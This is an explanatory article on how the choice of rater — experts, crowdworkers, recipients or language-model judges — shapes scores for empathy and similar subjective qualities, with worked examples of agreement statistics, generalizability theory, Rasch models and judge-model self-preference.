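# How the choice of rater affects scores for empathy and other subjective qualities in language model evaluation

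## What is rated, who rates it and how a score is produced

Many tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have known right answers, as in arithmetic. Empathy, the novelty of an idea and the quality of an essay have no answer key, so a person or another model has to read what the model wrote and score it. This rater may be a professor of communication, a stranger paid by the task, the person who received the reply, or another language model. Different raters can give the same text different scores.

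*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compares how three communication experts and a crowdworker, a person hired online for small tasks, scored the same short reply from a mental health forum on Reddit. A stranger had written it to someone who had posted about being alone. It included the sentences "Being alone is difficult" and "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?", and the stranger also mentioned reconnecting with an old friend. On a scale from 0 to 2 for how well the reply explored the other person's feelings, the crowdworker gave it a 2. The experts all gave it a 1, because they found the question superficial and thought it pushed the work of support back onto the lonely person. The experts and the crowdworker also disagreed about how much understanding the reply showed. The experts saw a weak sign of it in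 "Being alone is difficult", while the crowdworker saw a strong sign in the remark about the friend.

Researchers make several decisions to get from the word "empathy" to either of those numbers. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe these decisions using a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. Researchers start with a construct, the quality they want to measure, and narrow it to an explicit definition tied to something visible in the text. They then write a rubric, the instructions and scale that raters apply, and choose the raters. Each rater reads a reply and picks a point on the scale. The researchers average these ratings for each model to get its result on a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models.

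The choice of rater most obviously affects the step where someone picks a point on the scale, but it also affects the steps before and after. Wallach and colleagues advise tailoring the guidelines to the people who will use them, since a linguist and a crowdworker need different explanations. After the rating, the rule for combining scores determines how much one rater's habits affect the result.

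### Which empathy

Psychologists do not agree on what empathy is. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014; in print 2016) collected 43 different definitions in their review *Empathy* and did not claim to have found them all. Some definitions cover only emotion, some only understanding, and many include both.

Affective empathy is sharing or resonating with another person's feeling. Cognitive empathy is understanding that feeling and the person's point of view. A rater reading a text can look only for expressions of either kind. *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models deliver medical diagnoses, gives an example of each. A doctor who tells a patient "I feel sad for you and am here with you" expresses affective empathy. A doctor who says "I know you are sad and this is hard for you" expresses cognitive empathy, because the doctor names the patient's feeling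 without claiming to share it.

Cuff and colleagues reserve "empathy" for feeling as another person feels, and call sorrow or concern for that person sympathy. A rater who strictly followed this distinction might hesitate to label "I feel sad for you" as empathy, though Yao and colleagues give it as a plain example of affective empathy.

Definitions also differ on whether empathy belongs to a person or to a piece of communication. More than a quarter of the definitions Cuff and colleagues found describe an ability or capacity, which suggests a lasting trait. Empathic communication, by contrast, is wording that responds to someone's feelings and is meant to make them feel understood. Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) describes it as a set of speech patterns that people can learn.

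People's ratings of their own empathy can differ from the ratings their messages receive. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people filled in two questionnaires about their own empathy and then tried to comfort a chatbot that played somebody in trouble. Judge models, which are language models used to rate text, scored the participants' messages. The questionnaire answers explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in those scores. After their conversations, 87 percent of participants believed they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the judge models rated only 9 percent as having done so effectively, a figure that depends on how strict the models were. The models' ranking has some outside support, because lay readers who compared pairs of these conversations usually preferred the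 higher-scoring one when the gap in scores was wide.

An evaluator can judge a language model's empathy only from what it communicates, since a questionnaire about the model's own empathy just produces more text. In *Are Large Language Models More Empathetic than Humans?*, Welivita and Pu (2024) call it debatable whether questionnaires designed for people apply to language models at all, though other researchers have given them to GPT-3.5. Kumar and colleagues deliberately left trait empathy out of their 2025 comparison of raters.

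Some rubrics still include the older idea of empathy as an inner state. For the top mark in affective empathy, Yao and colleagues require a reply that "genuinely shares in" the speaker's emotional state. A rater can see from the text whether a reply acknowledges a feeling but not whether the sharing is genuine, so each rater has to decide what wording counts as evidence of it.

### A rubric in detail: EPITOME

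The Reddit scores came from the EPITOME rubric, which Sharma, Miner and colleagues developed with clinical psychologists in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). Earlier scales were designed for face-to-face conversation, where tone of voice conveys some of the empathy, so the team adapted them to short written exchanges between strangers. A rater scores three "mechanisms" separately, giving 0 for no communication of empathy, 1 for weak and 2 for strong. Emotional reactions are the affective mechanism, and interpretations and explorations are the cognitive ones. The examples below all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

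| Mechanism | What the rater looks for | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Warmth, compassion or concern felt by the supporter | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Understanding of the other person's feelings and experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Interest in feelings and experiences that the post does not mention | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

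A reply that only gives advice or facts, such as "Try talking to friends", scores 0 throughout, as does an abusive reply. Such advice might score above 0 under Welivita and Pu's broader definition, which adds a third component, compassionate empathy, that includes being moved to help.

Careful raters can still disagree under these rules. Sharma and colleagues count a description of a similar experience as a strong interpretation, so the crowdworker who gave a 2 for the remark about the old friend had some support in the rubric. The experts' 1 was also defensible, since the remark did not directly mention feelings. However, crowdworkers rarely gave a 1 on this mechanism. Of the 10,143 replies in the full dataset, they marked 2,672 as strong interpretations and only 293, about 3 percent, as weak ones, so they used the three-point scale almost as a yes-or-no question.

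Talking about oneself can count as a fault under Lend an Ear, a different rubric that Kumar and colleagues use in both of their studies. Raters answer six questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Three cover what a supporter should do: validate emotions, encourage the other person to say more, and show understanding. The other three cover unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, and dismissing emotions. In the 2026 study, the team added the first three scores and subtracted the others, so a total can range from −12 to 12.

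With this scoring, a disagreement between raters can change a judgement from positive to negative, or the reverse. One supporter in the Lend an Ear data wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts read this as dismissing the partner's emotions, because it treated one person's trouble as everybody's. One crowdworker agreed with them. Others read it as validating the partner, encouraging them to say more, and showing understanding.

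### The raters

Experts are trained in the construct being rated, but they are few and their time is expensive. The three experts in the 2025 comparison, two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar, also co-wrote the paper, and each gave 1,050 ratings.

Crowdworkers are easier to find, and their training varies by study. Sharma and colleagues hired eight, trained each of them by phone for 30 to 60 minutes, and gave feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. Welivita and Pu gave 1,000 participants a tutorial on the components of empathy, with example dialogues.

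Only the recipient of a reply knows how it felt to receive it. In Perceived Empathy, one of the datasets that Kumar and colleagues reused, 501 people recorded an account of a complex personal situation, received a written response and rated how heard it made them feel. Another 1,449 people then estimated how the response would make that person feel. Although the two questions sound similar, the second group was predicting a feeling that the first group reported. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the empathy a supporter expresses may differ from the empathy a recipient perceives, but they did not ask recipients for ratings because they considered it difficult and ethically risky to collect them from people in distress.

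Judge models are the newest kind of rater. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (May 2023) says it was the first paper to propose using them in place of human raters. It argued that careless human raters can ruin a comparison between systems, and that researchers can rarely bring back the same people to repeat one. It found that a model given the same instructions and questions as the human raters produced results similar to those of experts. A month later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) extended the idea to chatbots and reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That result concerned general preferences between answers, so it does not show how well a model judges empathy. Developers soon began training models specifically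 to judge, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists several from 2023, some of which work from an explicit rubric.

In practice the procedure is simple. Yao and colleagues put each reply into a template with a description of the three scale points, sent it to GPT-4o or Claude 3.7, and asked for a number and a one-sentence reason. A short program then extracted the number. (Developers have since replaced both models with newer ones.)

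The template can also specify which kind of human the model should imitate. In *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialog Responses* (2024), the prompts for EPITOME begin by describing the model as "a crowdsourcing annotator". In 2025, Kumar and colleagues told their model that it was "an empathic communication expert" and gave it a long explanation of good listening and three examples that experts had already scored. The judge model therefore had some of the experts' standards before it rated anything, which could help explain why its scores resemble theirs.

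### From scale points to a benchmark average

To compare four language models with humans, Welivita and Pu took 2,000 opening lines from conversations about emotional situations and collected a reply to each line from a human and from each model. Five groups of 200 crowdworkers rated the replies as Bad, Okay or Good, and each person rated ten. The researchers had considered a five-point scale, but raters in a 100-person pilot agreed less when using it. GPT-4 received about 31 percent more Good ratings than the humans did, followed by Llama 2 with about 24 percent more, Mixtral with 21 and Gemini Pro with 10.

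Each group saw replies from only one source, so a brilliant reply by one model could not make another model's reply look poor, and the researchers could add new models later without starting again. But if one group rated more generously than another, the model it rated would seem more empathetic. To guard against this, Welivita and Pu balanced the groups for age and gender and checked that their members reported similar levels of empathy in themselves. They also asked participants to judge each reply against how they would have responded in the same situation, so the scores depended partly on each rater's own way of responding.

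Scores also depend on how researchers combine ratings. Each reply in the EPITOME data has a single rater, so its score directly reflects that person's habits. When Kumar and colleagues had several ratings for one reply, they used the median for experts and the mean for crowdworkers. Sharma and colleagues trained a smaller language model to reproduce their eight crowdworkers' labels and ran it on 235,000 exchanges, so those workers' interpretation of the rubric shaped the scores of many exchanges they had not read.

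Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract constructs have no agreed set of correct scores, so nobody can check an average of this kind against the true amount of empathy. Reliability is how consistently different raters, or one rater on different occasions, give the same material the same score. Validity is how well the scores reflect the construct they are supposed to measure. Scores from raters who all mistook politeness for empathy would be reliable but not valid.

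## How disagreement between raters is measured

Two raters can disagree because one consistently gives higher scores, because they prefer different replies, or because one scores erratically. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same material the same scores. Researchers measure it with several statistics that respond differently to each kind of disagreement, so the same two raters can show high agreement on one statistic and low agreement on another.

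Suppose one rater scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 for empathy on a five-point scale, and another scores the same replies 2, 3, 4 and 5. Raw agreement, the share of replies to which both give the same score, is zero. Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, is 1. Signed bias, the second rater's average minus the first's, is +1, and the plus sign means the second rater is more lenient.

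These raters have perfect rank consistency, since they put the replies in the same order, but poor absolute agreement, since they never give the same score. Which matters depends on how the scores will be used. If the second rater scores two chatbots to find the better one, both get the extra point and the comparison is unaffected. If a clinic accepts only chatbots that average 4 or more, a chatbot could pass only because of the extra point.

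### Two intraclass correlations

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) comes in one version for rank consistency and another for absolute agreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive both from a simple model in which every score is a sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + r + c + v

Here r is how far the reply's true score lies above or below the mean, c is the rater's leniency, and v is noise, meaning everything else. Each part has a variance, written σ², which measures how widely it spreads. Both coefficients divide the variance between replies by a total, but only the version for absolute agreement counts leniency in that total:

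ICC(C,1) = σ²(r) / [σ²(r) + σ²(v)]

ICC(A,1) = σ²(r) / [σ²(r) + σ²(c) + σ²(v)]

In the intraclass correlation coefficients ICC(C,1) and ICC(A,1), C stands for consistency and A for absolute agreement. The 1 means that the coefficient describes the reliability of a single rater's score. An average over several raters is more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much.

Nobody can observe these variances directly, so researchers estimate them from a table with n replies as rows and k raters as columns:

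ICC(C,1) = (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (k − 1) × MSE]

ICC(A,1) = (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + (k/n) × (MSC − MSE)]

MSR, the mean square for rows, measures how much the replies' averages differ. MSC does the same for the raters' averages, and MSE measures the variation that neither explains. In the example, the four replies average 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Their squared distances from the overall mean of 3 add up to 5. Multiplying by 2, the number of raters, and dividing by n − 1, which is 3, gives an MSR of 3.33. The raters' averages of 2.5 and 3.5 give an MSC of 2 by the same method. MSE is 0 because one rater scores every reply exactly one point higher than the other does. ICC(C,1) is therefore 3.33/3.33, or 1, and ICC(A,1) is 3.33/(3.33 + 1), or about 0.77.

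The ICC is as high as 0.77, even though the two raters never gave the same score, because scores vary widely between replies compared with the one-point gap between the raters. If the first rater had given 3, 3, 4 and 4 and the second 4, 4, 5 and 5, the gap would be the same but ICC(A,1) would fall to 0.40. An ICC always depends on how much the replies' scores vary as well as on the raters, so it is risky to compare ICCs from studies that used different replies.

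Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both the consistency and agreement coefficients when raters differ in leniency, because a consistency value well above the agreement value is a sign of bias. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), experts with psychiatric training and four judge models rated replies to 1,000 mental health conversations on a five-point scale. For empathy, GPT-4o gave an average of 4.775 and the experts 3.958, a signed bias of +0.817. GPT-4o's consistency with the experts, ICC(C,1), was 0.835, but its agreement with them, ICC(A,1), was only 0.288.

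The 0.835 measures how well GPT-4o ranked nine sources of replies after each source's scores were averaged over the conversations. It is little evidence of whether GPT-4o could pick the more empathetic of two single replies. The estimate is also uncertain because there were only nine sources to rank. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.33 to 0.89.

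ICC(C,1) ignores a rater's scores all moving up or down by the same amount, but not the scale being stretched or squeezed. Badawi and colleagues' description of it as insensitive to "affine shifts" is therefore too broad, because that term would include both kinds of change. If the second rater had squeezed the scores for the four replies into 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, the correlation would still be 1, but ICC(C,1) would drop to 0.80. A judge model that uses only the top half of a scale can therefore get a lower consistency score even if it ranks every reply correctly.

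### Agreement by chance, and the ceiling effect

Raters who use only a few points on a scale will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their usual mix of scores but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

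Kappa's correction for chance can produce a low value despite high agreement when nearly all scores are the same. Suppose two raters score the same ten replies. Each gives nine replies the top score of 5 and one reply a 4, but they choose different replies for the 4. They agree on eight replies, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would give a 5 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would give a 4 with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, which means slightly less agreement than expected by chance.

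The scores for these ten replies contain almost no evidence about whether the raters can tell better replies from worse ones, because most of the scores lie at the top of the scale. This loss of information is called a ceiling effect. The raw agreement of 80 percent hides the problem, and kappa exaggerates it. If both raters had given the 4 to the same reply, kappa would have been 1. Its value therefore depends entirely on where one rater put a single score, and it isn't evidence that the raters have opposite ideas of empathy.

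Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show the same effect with real data from two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, or 88 percent, but 52 of those agreements were passes, and kappa was only 0.18. The researchers then changed the agreements to 27 passes and 26 fails and left the seven disagreements alone. Raw agreement was still 88 percent, but kappa rose to 0.77.

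Kowalska and colleagues suggest also reporting agreement for each category separately. In the original data it was 94 percent for passes and 22 percent for fails, so the vets had trouble agreeing on the rare bad eyes. In the example of the ten replies, the same calculation gives 89 percent for the top score and zero for the lower one. Other coefficients avoid the low value. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes an extreme case in which kappa was negative but two alternatives, the AC1 index and the B-statistic, stayed close to the raw agreement. However, these alternatives can make raters who call everything excellent seem reliable, and such ratings are not much help to someone choosing between chatbots.

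Plain kappa also treats every disagreement as equally bad, so a 1 against a 5 counts the same as a 4 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. The usual weight is the square of the gap, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies* reports that 67 percent of a panel agreed on weighted kappa as the preferred statistic for ordered scores, but panellists complained that kappa values are hard to interpret.

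Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits crowdsourced data where each person sees only some of the replies. It calculates expected disagreement from all raters' pooled scores, whereas kappa uses each rater's own mix of scores.

The table gives all of these statistics for the two examples, with squared gaps as weights for both weighted kappa and alpha.

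| Statistic | Four replies, one rater always a point higher | Ten replies, nearly all top scores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% | 80% |
| Correlation | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| Kappa | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.71 | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.71 | −0.06 |
| ICC(C,1) | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| ICC(A,1) | 0.77 | −0.13 |
| Signed bias | +1 | 0 |

The ICCs in the second example are also negative, so changing the statistic does not solve the problem. An ICC estimates a share of variance, which cannot be below zero. Liljequist and colleagues explain that a negative ICC is a bad estimate, which can happen by chance, especially in small samples.

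A ceiling effect may also partly explain why Badawi and colleagues found lower ICC(C,1) values for safety than for guidance, which is how well a reply offers next steps. The four judge models' values ranged from 0.26 to 0.69 for safety and from 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance. The researchers suggest that the judge models lack the expertise to judge safety. However, the experts' average scores for the nine language models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96 on safety, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 on guidance. With such small differences in safety, even a competent judge could easily rank the nine models in the wrong order. A test of the judges' expertise would need more replies that experts consider unsafe.

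### Generalizability theory

The model behind the ICC has one term for leniency and puts everything else about the raters into noise. A benchmark has more sources of variation than that, because several systems answer several test items and several raters score the answers. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement, estimates a separate variance for each source. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies it to benchmarks scored by judge models and writes a score as:

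X = μ + s + i + j + si + sj + ij + sij + e

Here μ is the overall mean. The other terms would have these meanings in a benchmark for empathy:

| Term | Source of variation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | System | One chatbot's replies get higher scores in general |
| i | Item | Every chatbot's reply to a certain post gets a high score |
| j | Judge or other rater | One rater is more lenient |
| si | System and item | A chatbot replies unusually well to posts about grief |
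| sj | System and rater | A rater scores one chatbot higher than other raters do |
| ij | Item and rater | A rater is generous with every reply to a certain post |
| sij | All three together | A rater reacts in an unusual way to one particular reply |
| e | Repetition | The same rater gives the same reply a different score the next time |

The last two terms can be separated only if each rater scores the same reply more than once, because a single score combines the rater's consistent opinion of that reply with random variation. Anand therefore had every judge model score every reply three times.

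The next step is to calculate how reliably the benchmark separates the systems. With nᵢ items, nⱼ judges and nᵣ repetitions, the error variance in a comparison of systems is:

σ²(δ) = σ²(si)/nᵢ + σ²(sj)/nⱼ + σ²(sij)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(e)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that belongs to the systems once this error is included:

Eρ² = σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(δ)]

When the same raters score every system, their general leniency raises all the results equally, so the error excludes its variance, σ²(j), as in ICC(C,1). Leniency does not cancel out when different people rate each system, as in Welivita and Pu's study.

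The error includes σ²(sj), the variance due to judges' preferences for particular systems. Only adding judges can reduce this term, because the formula does not divide it by the number of items. Self-preference, the extra credit that a judge model gives its own or its family's answers, contributes to it. Judges from the same family could share this preference, and comparing them with one another would then not reveal it.

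Anand analysed 350,000 judgements, mostly of general answer quality on a 0–5 scale. In the main design, nine judge models scored answers from 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompts each. Differences between systems accounted for only 4.1 to 4.5 percent of the variance in scores on questions from two popular benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, but 19.2 percent on questions from a third, Arena-Hard. A single score on the first two is therefore very weak evidence of which system wrote the answer, although an average over many questions and judges is stronger evidence.

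These percentages depend on which systems take part, just as an ICC depends on which replies the raters see. When Anand kept only ten recent, strong models, the systems' share fell to between 1.9 and 4.2 percent on three of the study's four question sets. The same judges may be able to separate a weak model from a strong one but still be too noisy to rank the strongest models.

### The many-facet Rasch model

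Generalizability theory shows how much raters vary as a group, but it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The many-facet Rasch model does not assume equal steps, and it gives every rater and every reply its own position on a common scale. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use this version:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c)

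The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives the next score up, c + 1, and not c. The four terms on the right are:

- θ, the quality of the text. Better texts have better odds of the higher score.
- ρ, the severity of the rater, which is the opposite of leniency.
- δ, the difficulty of the dimension. High scores for exploring someone's feelings might be harder to earn than high scores for warmth.
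- τ(c), the threshold between the two neighbouring scores. The step from 4 to 5 may demand more than the step from 2 to 3.

Suppose a reply has quality 1, and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. For a rater with severity 0, the right side is 1, so the odds of the higher score are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. For a rater with severity 1, the right side is 0 and the odds are even. The model gives a direct estimate of how much changing the rater affects the chance of a higher score.

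The basic equation assumes that a strict rater is equally strict about every text and every dimension. If the ratings do not fit the model, researchers in the Rasch tradition treat the misfit as information about the raters or the rubric rather than changing the model to fit the ratings. They can also add terms to find where a rater's severity changes.

Cong and colleagues used the misfit to test whether people and judge models find the same cases hard. They fitted the statistical model separately to ratings of 1,600 news summaries from eight human raters and from 17 small open-weight models, then measured how far each summary's ratings were from the statistical model's predictions. Between the three human experts and the seven largest judge models, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality estimates but only 0.09 for the leftover errors. The judge models could therefore rank summaries much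 as the experts did and still have difficulty with different ones. These judges had at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger models might behave differently.

### A Rasch study of hate speech

Readers disagree about hate speech, as they do about empathy, and neither has an answer key. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had already rated. The rubric, built with Rasch methods, has ten questions, which range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered the same questions.

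Sachdeva and Boudol used 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each. They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from the human ratings, then estimated each model's severity, which in this study means slowness to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person. The models also differed from one another, with GPT-5.4 at −0.18 and Llama 3.3 70B at −1.27. Under the Rasch equation, that gap makes Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers about three times GPT-5.4's.

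However, a single figure for severity doesn't show how a model's severity varies between questions. The models were especially likely to say yes when asked whether a comment was hate speech, but they were generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88 percent of both the people and the models called it violent, but 75 percent of the people also considered it genocidal, compared with 11 percent of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models read the extreme questions more literally. Subtracting a constant from a model's scores would not correct this, because the scores are too high on some questions and too low on others.

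On the overall question about hate speech, the models agreed with one another more than the human raters did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 against 0.66. Yet this was also the question on which the models agreed least with people. Their average weighted kappa with the median human answer was 0.70, the lowest of all ten questions. The models seem to share a broader idea of hate speech than most of the human raters had. A team that checked its judge models only against one another would miss this difference.

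The thresholds also showed a fault that agreement statistics missed. On a working scale, "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree". The models' thresholds were out of order for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, which usually means that raters hardly use some of the middle answers. Yet alpha among the models was an acceptable 0.76 for violence. The human raters had trouble with these scales too, and the analysis of their ratings merges the five answers to each of these questions into two. The EPITOME ratings of empathy may well have the same fault, since Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers rarely used the middle score for interpretations.

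Some of the models' severity came from the order of the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, so that genocide came first, most models became more severe. The change was statistically significant for the four least capable models. For the most affected one, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the less hateful of two neighbouring answers rose by 84 percent. Severity also depended on whom a comment attacked. Compared with what their general severity predicted, all nine models were more likely to find hatefulness in comments about Muslims, and they were mostly less likely to find it in comments about gay people.

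The models still ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people did. The rank correlation between a scale built from the models' ratings of 5,990 comments and one built from the human ratings was 0.92. The models would therefore be fairly safe for finding the most hateful comments in a large collection, but less safe for deciding which comments cross a fixed threshold or for comparing the abuse that different groups receive.

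### Internal consistency and the halo effect

Some evaluators have only one judge model and no human ratings. They may be tempted to calculate an internal-consistency coefficient, which measures how well the separate parts of a rubric agree with one another. For a checklist of K yes-or-no questions, the usual one is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient:

KR-20 = [K / (K − 1)] × [1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²]

Here p is the share of replies that pass a given question, Σ is the sum over all questions, and s² is the variance of the replies' total scores. The formula has no term for the judge, and the coefficient rises when replies that pass one question tend to pass the others.

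*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that KR-20 can mislead when it is read as a measure of a judge's reliability. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions by including or omitting particular facts, so the correct verdict on every checklist question was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked the answers against ten-question checklists and got 4.72 percent of the verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones. Reading 0.52 as the judge's reliability would make it seem mediocre, even though a perfect judge would also have scored 0.52.

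KR-20 depended mainly on the set of answers. In simulations with the same error rate, it went from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when quality varied widely. The near-perfect match in the real data was partly luck. If the judge's errors had been random, KR-20 would have been about 0.47, but they tended to fall on the same answers, which brought it back up to 0.52.

Errors that cluster in this way are a concern for empathy ratings because of the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of an item influences the scores for its separate qualities. A rater who finds a reply warm may also give it high marks for understanding and for encouraging the other person to talk, without looking for evidence of either. The scores for the separate qualities then agree more closely, so internal consistency rises even though the ratings are less accurate.

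A rater's scores for warmth and understanding may correlate because of a halo effect, where the rater's impression of one quality influences their score for the other, or because good replies really are both warm and perceptive. A second rater helps to distinguish these explanations. If the first rater's understanding scores correlate much more strongly with their own warmth scores than with the second rater's, at least part of the correlation probably comes from the rater and not the reply.

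Zhu concludes that supporting a claim about the judge itself requires either verdicts known to be correct or a deliberate change to the scoring method, such as rewording the judge's instructions. For empathy, evaluators have to change the rater or the instructions and measure how much the scores change.

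## How rating models differ in leniency, ranking and preference for their own answers

Several research teams have given the same texts to two or more judge models and compared the scores. A different judge may be more lenient and score everything higher, rank the replies differently, or show self-preference by giving extra credit to replies from itself or its own model family.

Self-preference is the hardest of these to measure, because a model that rates leniently or writes better replies can appear to favour itself. Suppose chatbots A and B each write some replies, and then each rates all of them for empathy on a five-point scale. A gives its own replies an average of 4.5 and B's replies 4.0. B gives A's replies 4.0 and its own 3.5. Both chatbots rate A's replies half a point higher than B's, and A rates both sets half a point higher than B does. These two differences explain all four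 averages, so there is no sign of self-preference, even though A rates its own replies higher than B's.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use a general version of this reasoning:

score = μ + a + b + γ

- μ is the overall mean.
- a is the judge's leniency.
- b is the average quality of the writer's answers, as the judges see it.
- γ is whatever this judge gives this writer beyond what leniency and quality predict. It corresponds to the system-and-rater term in generalizability theory.

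Self-preference is a positive γ when the judge and the writer are the same model or come from the same family. Comparing one judge's scores for its own and other models' answers removes the judge's leniency but not differences in quality. Comparing several judges' scores for the same answers removes quality but not leniency. Researchers have to subtract both to isolate γ. When two judges have also written all the answers, the calculation is:

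interaction = (A's score for A − A's score for B) − (B's score for A − B's score for B)

In the example, this is 0.5 − 0.5, or zero. A positive result would not show which of the two judges was responsible, or that either had recognised its own writing. A model might tend to write long, warm replies and also rate such replies highly, whoever wrote them.

Estimates of self-preference can be far off if they ignore differences in answer quality. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four older open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) choose the better of two answers to 194 general prompts, making 9,312 judgements in total. Leniency doesn't matter in this design, because each judge must pick one answer per pair. When the researchers compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen seemed to favour itself by 16 percentage points and Yi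 not at all. But these figures mostly reflected which family wrote better answers, with a correlation of 0.95. When they instead compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both had a self-preference of 7.6 points.

### GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 as judges of diagnoses

Yao and colleagues' study of medical diagnoses has the same structure as the example of A and B. They wrote 156 prompts that asked a model to speak as a physician telling a patient about a diagnosis. The prompts combined ten pairings of age and illness, from obesity at 8 to Alzheimer's disease at 85, with different genders, geographical groups and levels of education. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 each wrote one speech per prompt. Each model then rated all 312 speeches for affective and cognitive empathy on separate scales from 1 to 3.

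| Judge | Affective, GPT-4o's speeches | Affective, Claude's speeches | Cognitive, GPT-4o's speeches | Cognitive, Claude's speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.679 | 2.346 | 2.87 | 2.83 |
| Claude 3.7 | 2.340 | 2.083 | 2.76 | 2.87 |

GPT-4o was the more lenient judge of affective empathy, scoring its own speeches 0.34 points higher and Claude's 0.26 points higher than the other judge did. The average gap of about 0.3 is sizeable on a scale that spans only two points. The judges' average scores for cognitive empathy were much closer.

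The two judges also disagreed about which speeches were better, so subtracting 0.3 from GPT-4o's affective scores would not make the judges interchangeable. Their affective scores correlated at 0.46 for Claude's speeches and 0.28 for GPT-4o's. For cognitive empathy, the correlations were 0.41 and −0.01. The −0.01 is hard to interpret because most of the cognitive scores were close to the maximum of 3.

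Yao and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.032 as evidence that the judges agree poorly on affective empathy. This correlation appears to pair GPT-4o's scores for Claude's speeches with Claude's scores for GPT-4o's speeches, since those are the two means listed beside it. If so, the judges were rating different texts, and the figure does not measure their agreement. The relevant correlations are the 0.46 and 0.28.

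#### Conclusions that depend on the judge

The choice of judge also affected the study's findings about patients. The table shows differences in average affective empathy, and asterisks mark those that Yao and colleagues found statistically significant.

| Speeches | Judge | Youngest and oldest patients minus middle-aged | High school or less minus medical degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | GPT-4o | +0.26* | +0.30* |
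| GPT-4o's | Claude 3.7 | +0.17 | +0.08 |
| Claude's | GPT-4o | +0.26* | +0.50* |
| Claude's | Claude 3.7 | +0.03 | +0.46* |

In GPT-4o's ratings, both models expressed more affective empathy towards children and older people, but in Claude's ratings neither model showed a significant age difference. The effect of education depended less on the judge. Both judges rated Claude as expressing more affective empathy to patients with less education, but only GPT-4o's ratings showed this for GPT-4o's speeches.

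A difference can lose statistical significance under a second judge even when the two judges roughly agree. For GPT-4o's speeches, the age difference was 0.26 under one judge and 0.17 under the other, which are fairly close. The gap between 0.26 and 0.03 for Claude's speeches is stronger evidence that the choice of judge mattered.

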